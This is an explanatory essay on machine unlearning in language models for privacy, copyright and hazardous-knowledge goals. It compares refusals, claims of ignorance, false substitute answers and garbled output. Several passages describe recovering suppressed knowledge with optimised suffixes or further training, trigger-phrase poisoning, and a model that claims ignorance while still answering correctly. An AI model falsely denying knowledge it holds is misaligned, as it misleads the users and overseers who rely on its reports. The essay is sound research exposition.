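# What a Language Model Should Say After Unlearning: Privacy, Copyright and Hazardous Knowledge

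## What unlearning does, and what a model can say afterwards

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows, or no longer contains, chosen data, knowledge or behaviour. The field grew out of data protection. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and researchers began to ask how a company could comply after training a model on that data. Lawyers still debate whether Article 17 applies to trained models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought new reasons for unlearning. Writers and publishers object when a model reproduces their work, and safety researchers want models that cannot help someone build a biological weapon.

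A database returns an empty result when someone looks up a deleted record, but a language model still produces some output when asked about material it has unlearned. Developers have to choose that output or accept whatever the model produces. Some researchers hold that the right output depends on why the developer wanted the material removed, while others want one standard for every case.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

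A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program builds a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the function again. To train the model, developers feed it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After thousands of pages that mention Paris as the French capital, these adjustments add up, and the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". The training procedure does not write facts into particular places.

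Most of what a useful model learns in training is general patterns. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that models also memorise a portion of their training data almost exactly, which is how a chatbot can recite a page of a novel. Either way, nobody can find an item in the model and delete it, because the parameters that produce one person's diagnosis also produce grammar, geography and other people's diagnoses. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes knowledge as entangled across millions or billions of parameters.

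The training data, by contrast, can be edited like a database. A developer can delete the unwanted documents and train again from scratch on the rest. This produces the never-trained model, the one that would exist if the material had not been there. Researchers often call this procedure the gold standard, but it is rarely practical. A large training run costs too much to repeat for every request, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, consider finding every document related to the target a worse obstacle.

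So developers usually start from the model they have and train it a little further, using two collections of text. The forget set holds the material the model is to forget. The retain set holds material on which the model must stay unchanged. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants, and the usual recipe adds two losses together:

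L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The forget term rewards forgetting the chosen material, the retain term penalises damage elsewhere, and the weight λ sets how much that damage counts. If λ is too small, the result is over-forgetting, in which the model loses knowledge or abilities the developer meant to keep. Ren and colleagues mention a model that lost material on bomb-making as well after unlearning on theft.

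Much of the research uses a benchmark called TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train an existing model briefly on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, the existing model knows nothing about them, so researchers can approximate the never-trained model with little computation by training on the other authors alone. Real requests are harder to define. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, complain that developers often don't specify the scope of what should be forgotten. A request to forget Harry Potter might cover only the text of the books, or it might also cover what the model learned about them from blogs and newspapers.

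### Removal and suppression

Suppose a model's training data included a plumber's web page with his private phone number on it. Removal means taking the page's influence out of the model's parameters, and the sure way to do that is to retrain from scratch without the page. Suppression means blocking the number or making it less likely to appear in an output, whether or not the parameters still carry it. For example, a filter could delete the number from each reply, but anyone who obtained the parameters and ran them without the filter could still get it.

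Removing data also doesn't guarantee that the information stays out of a model's output. Bogen and colleagues note that a retrained model has still learned the general form of phone numbers and may generate the deleted number anyway. They also describe a more troubling case, where a user enters a person's address and other details and the retrained model infers the person's health from data about similar people.

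Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intended removal or suppression, and then report evidence that the methods intended for removal mostly suppress. In one experiment, strings of characters optimised for the purpose and appended to a question brought back 54% of the forgotten knowledge. In others, a little further training on related but harmless text did the same. Researchers have also looked at the numbers that a model computes on the way from question to answer, its internal activations. After unlearning, the activations for forgotten questions form a separate cluster, while those for questions the model never met stay close to those for retained ones. That is odd if the knowledge is gone, since a forgotten question should then look like an unfamiliar one. It fits better with a model in which the forgotten topic has become a trigger for bad answers. (Recovery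 does not always prove that knowledge survived, however. The survey also covers attacks so powerful that they can make a model output text it never trained on.)

Ordinary maintenance can also undo suppression. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), apparent forgetting may vanish after unrelated training or after quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. This may not matter much to a developer who controls the whole system and only needs to keep certain text out of the output. *Position* (2026) accepts that avoiding disclosure is often sufficient for that goal, but argues that it is not unlearning.

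### Five kinds of output

After unlearning, a model can respond to a question about the material it was trained to forget in roughly five ways. The training method makes some of these responses more likely than others, but doesn't strictly determine which one the model gives.

A refusal is a reply that declines to help, such as "I can't help with that." Developers train the model to refuse by pairing forbidden questions with stock refusals, or they add an output filter that replaces its answers with refusals. In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), a model trained to answer harmful prompts with "I can't assist it" still produced harmful replies to 1% of the prompts in its forget set and to 3% of harmful prompts outside it. A filter leaves the model unchanged, but it must contain enough information about the forbidden content to recognise it.

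Some unlearning methods train a model to say it doesn't know. The simplest replaces the answer to every question in the forget set with a random choice from about a hundred phrasings of "I don't know"; according to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the variety keeps the model from fixing on a single phrase. Preference training raises the probability of "I don't know" and also lowers that of the old answer. Researchers often count refusals, such as "I can't help", and statements of ignorance together as rejections, but only a statement of ignorance denies that the model has the answer, and that denial may be false. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), Gu, Du and colleagues tested a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know about hazardous biology. The model often said so in conversation but kept picking correct answers in multiple-choice tests.

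A substitute answer is fluent, relevant and different from the forgotten one. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, deliberately train models to give such answers. They prompt the model for several plausible false answers to each forgotten question, then train it towards those and away from the true one. They use several because a model trained on a single false answer would repeat it with confidence. Substitutes also appear unintentionally after methods that scramble internal activations. RMU, a widely used method, trains the model until its activations on forget-set text point in a fixed random direction, but does not specify what the model should then output. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an RMU-trained model asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks,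 invented a description of the drug.

Loss ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards to lower the probability of the forgotten answer, typically produces garbled text. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishable Deletion* that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so whatever the old answer loses has to go to other tokens, and nothing in the training objective controls which. Mekala and colleagues measured the damage on TOFU by having a second model judge whether replies to forgotten questions were sensible. After forgetting 10% of the authors, loss ascent with a retain term scored 0.01 out of 1, a gentler variant called negative preference optimization scored 0.20, training towards "I don't know" scored 0.65, and their own substitute answers scored 0.86. Plain loss ascent scored 0.16 after forgetting 5% of the authors and 0.97 after forgetting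 10%, so the damage it does is also erratic.

Some researchers deliberately accept garbled text. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) train the model until its probabilities on forgotten material are spread widely over the vocabulary, and stop at a set threshold. They compare methods on a question about a Harry Potter book, which asks who the police arrested for the murders, according to the Riddles' cook. The right answer is Frank Bryce. Negative preference optimization still gave "Frank Bryce", RMU gave "Dobby", loss ascent collapsed, and BLADE gave "197". They picked this example to show their method at work, but they also give reasons to prefer "197". Nobody will mistake it for a fact, while "Dobby" could mislead, and a developer can convert such strings to "I don't know" before the user sees them. Mekala and colleagues worry that conspicuous nonsense can reveal what the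 developer tried to erase.

The fifth possibility is whatever the never-trained model would output, which has no fixed wording. Only retraining is certain to produce it. Loss ascent tries to approximate it by reversing the original training, and formal definitions of unlearning usually take it as their target. A model that was never trained on a fact may well make one up. Yuan and colleagues asked a stand-in for the never-trained model about TOFU authors it had not been trained on, and another model judged 74% of its answers to be made up. For example, the benchmark describes one author's parents as a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, but the stand-in said they were a makeup artist and a research scientist. TOFU probably exaggerates this tendency, since the stand-in had just been trained on confident answers about similar authors.

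### One model, three questions

In an invented case, a developer has applied unlearning to a chatbot for three reasons. A leaked clinic list in the training data identified a schoolteacher, Marta Ilves, as having epilepsy. A novelist complained that the chatbot recited her book. A safety team asked the developer to remove knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Three users then ask about these things.

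| Output | What illness does Marta Ilves have? | What is the next paragraph of this novel? | How could a laboratory make this virus spread more easily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss her health." | "I can't reproduce that book." | "I can't help with that." |
| Statement of ignorance | "I don't know of anyone by that name." | "I don't know how the book continues." | "I don't know how that works." |
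| Substitute answer | "She has diabetes." | A fresh paragraph in a similar style | A fluent procedure that fails |
| Garbled text | "she she 197 of" | A run of broken words | A run of broken words |
| Never-trained model | Perhaps ignorance, perhaps a guess | A continuation of its own | Whatever general biology allows, possibly correct |

Refusal seems to work well in the last column, because everybody knows that dangerous information about viruses exists and declining to give it reveals little. Refusing to answer about Marta Ilves might lead a user to conclude that there is something to find, especially if the chatbot answers "I don't know" about every other teacher in her town. With the novel, a lot depends on what the chatbot refuses to say. United States copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas or facts, so a chatbot that also declines to name the hero's sister withholds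 more than the law requires.

If a chatbot is asked about a private schoolteacher, "I don't know of anyone by that name" is the answer most people would expect. Claiming not to know a famous novel sounds absurd, and the chatbot contradicts itself if it then lists the characters. Claiming not to know about the virus withholds the procedure, just as a refusal would, but the claim may be untrue.

Substitute answers nearly reverse this ranking. A new paragraph may be just what the novelist's reader wanted, if it is not too close to the original. The answer "She has diabetes" attributes a false diagnosis to a real woman, and Yuan and colleagues foresee that a person in her position might have to reveal the truth to correct it. A fluent but useless laboratory procedure might waste a malicious user's time, but it would also mislead a vaccine researcher who asked in good faith.

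Garbled text gives no help with the virus and copies nothing from the book. It is a problem for Marta Ilves, though, because it appears only when her name comes up, and that leaves a trace. Privacy researchers test for similar traces with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given item was in a model's training data. A simple version checks whether the model assigns the item an unusually high probability, because training on a text raises its probability.

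The never-trained model would treat Marta Ilves as it treats any stranger and would have no memorised page of the novel to recite. Its answer about the virus depends on what else it trained on. Even if a developer deletes every paper on the subject, the model may still assemble part of the answer from ordinary biology textbooks, because the information behind such a procedure is spread over many documents.

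## The case for choosing the output by the purpose

Marta Ilves, the novelist and the safety team each wanted something different from the invented chatbot, and a reply that suits one of them can fail another. The view that developers should choose the output by the purpose of the request makes a rule out of this. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. People ask for unlearning because they fear a particular harm.
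2. The harm differs from request to request. With hazardous knowledge, someone might use the content to hurt people. With personal data, someone might link the information to the person it describes. With a copyrighted work, the model might copy the author's expression and give readers a free replacement for the book.
3. A reply bears on these harms through three separate properties: whether it withholds the content, whether it conceals the removal from an observer, and whether it keeps lawful uses of the material.
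4. No available reply has all three properties in every case, so a developer who settles on one reply gives something up.
5. The developer should therefore work out which harm the request aims to prevent, and give up only what doesn't matter for preventing it.

The conclusion depends on step 4. If one reply always withheld the content, concealed the removal and kept every lawful use, developers could give that reply every time, whatever the reason for removing the material. The never-trained model conceals the removal completely, since there is no removal to detect. But it may still work out a dangerous procedure from textbooks, and it lacks whatever it would have learned only from the deleted documents, including things people may lawfully ask about. Step 4 covers only the outputs researchers have tried so far, and a better method could overturn it.

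The properties in step 3 are separate because a reply can have one without the others. The refusal about Marta Ilves withholds her diagnosis but doesn't conceal the removal. A model that wasn't trained on the clinic list might correctly guess epilepsy. That reply would give no sign of a removal, but it would reveal her diagnosis. A chatbot that refuses every question about the novel withholds the text but also prevents lawful uses.

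| Goal | Withholds the content | Conceals the removal | Keeps lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Essential, in any wording. A paraphrased procedure works as well as the original. | Unimportant. Everyone knows that such procedures exist and that developers block them. | Important. Doctors and vaccine researchers need the biology next to the dangerous part. |
| Personal data | Essential, in any wording. A paraphrased diagnosis exposes the person just as much. | Essential. A sign that the developer removed something tells an observer that there was something to remove. | Less important. Few strangers have a lawful use for a private person's diagnosis, though the model should still answer about her namesakes. |
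| Copyright | Essential only for the author's expression. The law leaves facts and ideas free. | Mostly unimportant. The book's existence is public. | Essential. Readers may lawfully discuss, summarise and criticise the book. |

In this table, a refusal is enough for the virus, the teacher needs a reply that looks like ordinary ignorance, and the novelist needs only a block on reproducing her text. The "less important" cell is the least certain, because it assumes a private person. Voters have a lawful interest in a politician's record, and a model that treated the politician like Marta Ilves would withhold that record from them.

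### How a reply gets its properties

The wording of a reply doesn't determine any of these properties by itself. Whether a reply conceals the removal depends on how the model answers questions about other people. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) assumes that a well-behaved chatbot with no answer will refuse or admit that it doesn't know. If so, a refusal about Marta Ilves looks the same as a refusal about any stranger and doesn't reveal the removal. But in the test by Yuan and colleagues, the stand-in for a never-trained model made up most of its answers about unfamiliar authors. If a chatbot guesses about strangers, "I don't know" stands out as a reply about Ilves.

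Small differences in wording also matter. Yang and colleagues reprint a stock list of "I don't know" replies that researchers use in training. One of them is "That hasn't been included in my training data." This would be false of Marta Ilves, and it would conceal more than a plain "I don't know" because it denies that the model was trained on her data, which is what an observer wants to find out. Another is "I'm afraid I can't provide an answer to that," which a suspicious reader could take for a refusal. A model trained on the whole list will give some replies that conceal the removal better than others.

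The usual measurements don't show whether a model declined in a way that reveals the removal. Gu and colleagues, for example, detect rejections with a program that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer", for single words such as "sorry" and "unclear", and for replies that begin with "No". They compared the program's results with a language model's on 4,000 responses, so it may well give a fair count of how often a model declines.

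Whether a reply preserves lawful uses depends mostly on how far it spreads to other questions. Liu and colleagues warned that empty replies must stay within the scope of the unlearning request, or users will run into constant rejections. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) measured this spread for a method that trains a model to answer "No idea" to forgotten questions. The test used 400 questions on neighbouring topics that the model was supposed to keep, each asked in ten wordings. The exact words "No idea" never appeared, but 3.4% of the replies were some kind of refusal and another 0.8% were broken repetitions of refusal words. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. These rates are low, but the model had trained on these same questions during unlearning, so it might do worse on neighbouring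 questions it had not seen.

Whether a model withholds content depends on how hard somebody tries to get it. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this point about TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. TOFU uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's scores with those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. The unlearning method passes if the test finds no clear difference (a p-value above 0.1). A pass covers only the benchmark's own questions, so it is weak evidence that nobody can get the same information another way. This matters more in some rows of the table than in others. Someone who wants a weapon, or wants to expose a former partner, may rephrase the question for hours, while most people who ask about a novel will not.

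### Where the parts of the rule come from

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety as the motivations that recur across surveys of the field. The rule that ties each goal to a different reply combines ideas from papers with different aims, none of which states the whole rule.

*Large Language Model Unlearning*, one of the first papers on the subject, argues that success depends on context. Its ByteDance researchers listed five uses for unlearning: removing harmful replies, removing copyrighted content, removing false answers, honouring users' withdrawal of consent, and keeping up with changing policies. They reasoned that no single test of forgetting will fit every case, because a language model can produce almost any text, while an image classifier chooses from a short list of labels. After a harmful question, for example, success means a harmless reply. They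 also said they were not trying to match a model that had never been trained on the unwanted data.

However, they required very little of a good reply. Their method used only examples of bad output, on the assumption that the developer couldn't pay people to write good answers. Without good examples, they argued, the best a developer can do is stop the bad output, so for copyrighted text they accepted replies unrelated to the work, including unreadable strings. This conflicts with the copyright row of the table, because an unreadable string copies nothing but also doesn't tell a reader who wrote the book or what happens in it. The researchers were setting priorities for a developer with little money, and they did not claim that copyright law requires unreadable replies. They also preferred no answer to a wrong one. Their example of a wrong answer came from another team's model, which described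 Harry Potter as an actor, writer or director after unlearning.

Their own trials show how a low bar can harm lawful uses. They ran loss ascent on a small model to make it forget harmful replies. After about 200 batches of training, the model still gave harmful replies, even though its loss on harmful text had risen above 60, which looks like thorough forgetting. After about 1,000 batches, it produced only blank space for some harmful questions, but it also answered an ordinary question about the languages of Europe by repeating the word "Answer".

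*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) blames such failures on methods that don't specify the scope of the forgetting or how the model should behave afterwards. It proposes that developers state both in advance, and it uses a language model to write suitable replies. The prompt for that model has a blank for the topic to forget, and asks for a reasoned refusal with a constructive alternative. The developer therefore chooses the output, but it is the same kind of output for every topic.

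In the forget term of the training loss, Liu and colleagues had already made the reply something the developer must fill in:

L_forget = average of ℓ(y_f | x; θ) over the forget set

Here x is a question about the forgotten material, θ is the model's parameters, y_f is the reply the developer wants, and ℓ is small when the model gives y_f a high probability. The formula does not determine y_f. Liu and colleagues surveyed earlier work in which some researchers aimed for replies close to a retrained model's, some for irrelevant replies and some for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues considered it crucial to remove the influence of data when the purpose is protecting intellectual property, and more practical to remove a capability when the purpose is safety. But their illustration for personal information uses a method that trains the model to reject the question. Under the three-way rule, that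 is the wrong choice for a private person unless the model also rejects questions about strangers.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make a similar distinction formally. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure. In their terms, untraining aims for A(D − S), the model trained on everything except S. Unlearning, which they define more narrowly than usual, aims for A(D − S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the concept that S illustrates. Suppose S is fifty papers on making viruses more transmissible and the training data contains thousands. Perfect untraining removes only what the fifty papers added, which may be almost nothing, since the model can learn the same methods from the rest. In that case, a correctly untrained model still answers the question.

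They class requests to delete a user's data or remove particular copyrighted sentences as untraining, and requests to remove dangerous knowledge as unlearning. The distinction explains why the table treats concealment as unimportant for hazardous knowledge. A membership inference test might find no sign that the fifty papers were in the training data even though the model retained full knowledge of the subject. The test would indicate success, but the public would be no safer. For Marta Ilves the two targets may be the same. If the leaked list is the only place in the training data where her illness appears, the list is both S and S_full.

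So Triantafillou and colleagues separate hazardous knowledge from the other two goals, but they don't distinguish personal data from copyright. According to the survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a model breaches someone's privacy if it reveals sensitive facts about them in any words, whereas copyright covers only the wording of a work. The survey concludes that tests for exact copies may be enough to check compliance with copyright but not with privacy. Its conclusion about copyright is too lenient on developers. As Bogen and colleagues point out, United States courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" in expression, so a close imitation can infringe without repeating a sentence.

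*UnUnlearning* (2024) offers support both for refusing hazardous questions and for hiding the removal of personal data. The paper is mainly about users who put forgotten knowledge back by typing it into the prompt. Because deleting the knowledge can't prevent this, the paper suggests that it may be better to teach a model explicitly that some subjects are off limits, although developers would have to foresee the harmful uses. It also notes that a mechanism meant to protect privacy can itself leak information. For example, refusing to discuss one particular schoolteacher could reveal that the teacher's data was removed.

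### Removal, suppression and the five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why the purpose should matter, although they wrote about what unlearning can achieve, not which reply a model should give. They start by distinguishing removal from suppression, then identify five mismatches between unlearning methods and people's aims for them.

Suppression can't replace removal. If a statute required a company to take an item out of its training data, preventing the model from outputting the item would probably not be enough. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. The plumber's phone number was one example, and another is an image generator that could draw something like Mickey Mouse after training without unlicensed pictures of him. The developer also has to decide what to delete, and there is often no natural boundary. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a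 developer could delete every picture of him but miss the people in Halloween costumes, or delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue and lose far more than requested.

The next two mismatches arise after training. First, a model can produce outputs its testers never saw, because users supply information of their own, sometimes enough for the model to infer a stranger's illness. Second, a harmless output can be put to harmful use. A detail about one chemical reaction could be all that somebody needs to finish making a toxic molecule. The last mismatch is that deleting some facts can unintentionally change a model's answers to questions with no obvious connection to them.

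The mismatches fit the table fairly well. Removal and suppression can happen separately, so a model can conceal a removal without withholding the content. Unintended consequences are the main threat to lawful uses. The fourth mismatch limits the whole approach, because choosing the reply cannot control what a person does with it.

Bogen and colleagues also show that privacy law can call for quite different remedies. If a company trained on somebody's data without consent, and the missing consent is the main complaint, the remedy is to remove the data, and suppressing outputs may be irrelevant. The model might even go on drawing conclusions about that person, provided they rest on data that the company processed with proper consent. In a 2019 ruling, by contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain links out of its search results in the member states,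 but did not necessarily require anyone to delete the underlying information. The rule therefore has to start from the specific harm rather than from the general category of privacy.

The two remedies can also conflict, because a filter has to store some of what it blocks. When Facebook tried to stop people from posting intimate images of others without their consent, it asked the people in the images to upload them so that it could identify copies. A person who wants no company to hold the information at all will not be satisfied with a filter that contains her name.

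They advise researchers to evaluate a given technique against a given legal regime, because general claims about unlearning are likely to be wrong. They suspect that suppression is often what interested parties care about, and they expect judges and regulators to ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. This supports fitting the method to the purpose, but it doesn't determine what the model should say. They classify refusals, statements of ignorance and substitute answers as suppression, and under the rule a developer should choose among them with care.

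### What the rule takes for granted

The argument first assumes that a request aims to prevent a harm that an output could cause. But sometimes the wrong lies in the training itself, as with the missing consent. *Position* describes another such case. A company trains its model on worked mathematical solutions taken without permission from a competitor's model, and its own model gets better at mathematics. The competitor then demands that the company unlearn them. Even if the model withheld every solution, gave no sign of the removal and kept all lawful uses, the company would still benefit from the improvement, which only removal would take away. The rule therefore works for harms caused by what a model tells its users, but other harms need a second rule about the parameters.

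The rule also assumes that each request has one purpose. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark that scores unlearning on six criteria, begins with a request that has three. An author who asks a developer to unlearn the Harry Potter books may expect the model to stop copying the text, to lose its factual knowledge of the story, and to give no sign that the books were in the training data. Only the first belongs to copyright as the table describes it. The second asks for more than the law protects, and the third gives a bestseller the protection meant for private information such as medical records. The rule can't satisfy all three wishes and also let readers discuss the plot with the model.

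Triantafillou and colleagues say that whether a method must meet all of the criteria in MUSE depends on the problem. That is sensible when a developer can name the problem. For a request like this author's, somebody must first decide which of the three expectations the developer should meet, and how the model was trained has no bearing on that decision. A defender of the rule can reply that it applies to each harm separately, so a request with two purposes gets two requirements. This works as long as some reply meets both, but mixed requests are hard because sometimes no reply does.

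Finally, the developer has to know the purpose, and the law gives less guidance than the table suggests. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes that the wording of regulations does not define a technical postcondition, meaning a testable statement of what must be true of the model afterwards. A company may be certain that an erasure request is valid and still not know whether "I can't discuss her health" would satisfy it. The survey also notes that copyright requests may target a passage, an entity such as a character, or a whole domain. Blocking reproduction is a clear instruction for a passage but much less clear for a domain.

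People can also misstate their purpose, and the rule gives them a reason to. Personal data gets the most secretive treatment of the three goals, because the reply must hide that anything is missing. A businessman who wants the public to forget his fraud conviction would therefore benefit from calling his request a privacy matter. If the developer believes him, users will see what looks like ordinary ignorance and have no reason to search further, whereas a refusal would have made them curious. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* warns that someone could misuse a very robust removal method to suppress legitimate information, and advises developers to consider the source and legitimacy of a request. The survey takes a similar view of privacy requests, where it counts the authority of the person asking as well as the change in the model's behaviour. The benchmark study also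 recommends that developers keep records that an auditor can check. The developer or a regulator could hold these records without showing them to people who are merely curious about Marta Ilves.

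## Two cases for one standard: the never-trained model and the honest model

A developer who applies one standard to every unlearning request doesn't have to find out why somebody made it. The businessman with the fraud conviction would gain nothing by calling his request a privacy matter, because the result would be the same. Some defenders of a single standard think the developer should reproduce the never-trained model, whatever that model would say, and others think the developer should make the model admit what it no longer knows.

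### Retraining as the definition of unlearning

The three Yonsei University researchers who wrote *Position* define unlearning by comparison with retraining. Let D be the training data, F the forget set within it, and R everything in D except F. Training involves chance, because the procedure usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the documents, so two runs on the same data give two different models. The researchers therefore compare all the models that a procedure could produce, with the probability of each. Exact unlearning means

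P(Θ′) = P(Θ_R)

Here Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on R, and P(·) is the probability distribution over possible models. If the equation holds, nobody can tell from the finished model whether the developer unlearned F or retrained without it.

Developers can rarely achieve this with a large model, so most researchers settle for an approximate version:

Dist(P(Θ′), P(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

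Dist measures how far apart two distributions are, and τ is the largest distance the developer will accept. A popular choice of Dist comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record in its data. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models, it requires that

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same inequality hold with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged.

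Suppose S is the set of models that answer "epilepsy" when someone asks about Marta Ilves's health, and 2% of the models trained without the clinic list would guess it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, unlearning must produce a model in S between 0.9% and 3.2% of the time. The upper limit keeps the diagnosis from leaking. The lower limit is needed because an observer could work out that somebody had intervened if models trained without the list sometimes guessed epilepsy and the unlearned model never did.

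The approximate definition is only as strict as the distance it uses, Dist, which can compare parameters or replies to a chosen set of prompts. If the list of prompts is short enough, a developer could satisfy the definition by suppression alone. The Yonsei researchers accept many choices of Dist and require only that the comparison be with a model retrained on R.

Most methods called unlearning don't aim at this target, and the researchers want other names for them. They use "suppression" for methods that lower the probability of the old answer, "obfuscation" for methods that scramble internal activations or spread the probabilities out, and "editing" for replacing one fact with another. Training a model to refuse or to say "I don't know" is a form of alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

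Their reason is that the training data doesn't determine what the model may say in these cases, so somebody has to decide. A model that must not help with bombs could withhold only step-by-step instructions, or also a good deal of chemistry. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital? A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. Retraining avoids these decisions by removing a list of documents, F, but somebody has to draw up that list, and for Stephen King that raises many of the same questions.

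The Yonsei researchers say that suppression, editing and refusal are valuable, and they decline to say which objective is preferable. Their claim is about what should be called unlearning. A developer could accept it, still choose the output according to the purpose, and call only one of the choices unlearning. The claim becomes a rival to the purpose rule only if one adds that people who ask for unlearning are entitled to the never-trained model.

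### Skills learned from unauthorised data

The best argument for adding it is the case of a company that trained its model on a competitor's worked mathematical solutions. Suppose the model solves 55% of a set of difficult problems but would have solved 40% without that training. The company then trains the model to refuse every problem in the competitor's collection. A test that uses only those problems would show complete forgetting, but the model would still solve 55% of new ones.

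*Position* recommends testing the model on new problems of a different kind and comparing its score with the never-trained model's. In this example, a score of 55% means the data still influences the model, and a score of 25% means the model has forgotten too much. The right score is 40%, the same as the never-trained model's, even though users get a worse model. The researchers admit that this is often uncomfortable, since the data a company must give up may be what made its product good.

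They make the same argument about poisoning, where someone plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave, for example whenever a certain phrase appears. The planted documents don't have to contain the bad behaviour, so a model that can't repeat them may still misbehave. They cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning.

The purpose rule doesn't help in either case, as conceded in the previous section. But these examples show only that some requests call for the never-trained model, not that the novelist or the safety team needs it.

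An obvious difficulty is that nobody will retrain a frontier model to check the result. The Yonsei researchers answer that a goal can be distinct even if it is hard to reach. When retraining costs too much, they ask developers to use the best available substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before F entered training, and to state clearly what it leaves out. A developer with no good substitute should claim only that the model withholds the material.

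### How TOFU measures the distance

The TOFU benchmark fits this definition better than most, because it compares each unlearned model with a stand-in for the never-trained one. Its main measure starts from the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues give it as

TR = (1/N) · Σ P(wrong answer i | question) / P(right answer | question)

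N is the number of wrong answers, and P is the average probability the model gives each token of an answer. The right answer is paraphrased, and the wrong answers resemble it.

Suppose the question is about the parents of one of the invented authors. A model trained on the answer might give the right one a probability of 0.6 and three wrong ones 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, for a truth ratio of 0.1. A model never trained on it should give all four about the same probability, for a ratio near 1. After heavy loss ascent, the right answer might have 0.01 and the wrong ones 0.2 each, for a ratio of 20. A ratio of 20 is as suspicious as 0.1, since anyone who can see the probabilities could find the right answer by picking the least probable one.

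TOFU calculates a ratio for every forgotten question, once with the unlearned model and once with the stand-in. It then compares the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of ratios below each possible threshold in each set and takes the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value the forget quality, and higher is better.

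The result depends heavily on the number of questions. TOFU has 40 forgotten questions when a model must forget 1% of the authors and 400 when it must forget 10%. With 40 questions, a largest gap of ten percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.99, so the model passes easily. With 400 questions, the same gap gives about 0.04, below the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the model fails. Good forget quality on the smallest set is therefore weak evidence that the model matches the never-trained one.

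Many researchers use TOFU's questions without the stand-in and measure word overlap with the correct answer. They typically use ROUGE-L recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the reply in the same order. If lower is always better, "I don't know" gets a nearly perfect score and the stand-in does much worse. Yuan and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.41 for the stand-in, though it never trained on the forgotten authors. For example, its false answer about the makeup artist and the research scientist still repeats the author's name and words such as "father" and "and her mother". *Position* therefore objects that a blanket refusal can drive the overlap towards zero and move the model away from the one it should match.

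The results for BLADE, the method that stops once the model is uncertain enough, illustrate this well. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine three numbers in a harmonic mean, an average that a single low value pulls down sharply. The numbers are the model's performance on material it should keep, one minus the probability of the forgotten answers, and one minus the word overlap. These are their results for a small model that had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors:

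| Model | Performance on kept material | Probability of forgotten answers | Word overlap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

The retrained model is described as an upper bound, yet BLADE clearly beats it, including on the smaller forget sets, by giving the forgotten answers far less probability than a model that never saw them. BLADE raises the entropy on forgotten tokens, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, to 70% of the maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 of them. A model that writes fluent guesses can't be that uncertain about most tokens.

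Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also ran membership inference tests. A strongly negative score means that the model still shows signs of having trained on the forgotten text, and a positive score nominally means that unlearning went too far. BLADE was the only method with consistently positive scores. They interpret this as clean forgetting, because the model kept its other abilities. Under the definition in *Position*, the positive scores are a departure from the target. If the aim is only to withhold the material, BLADE's result is excellent, although further training on the forgotten text weakened its forgetting in their tests.

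### Unpredictable and invented answers

Yuan and colleagues doubt that the never-trained model is a sensible target. They point out that the idea comes from small classifiers, which researchers could retrain and compare with the unlearned model. That comparison is not feasible for a large language model, and they conclude that nobody can predict how the never-trained model would behave.

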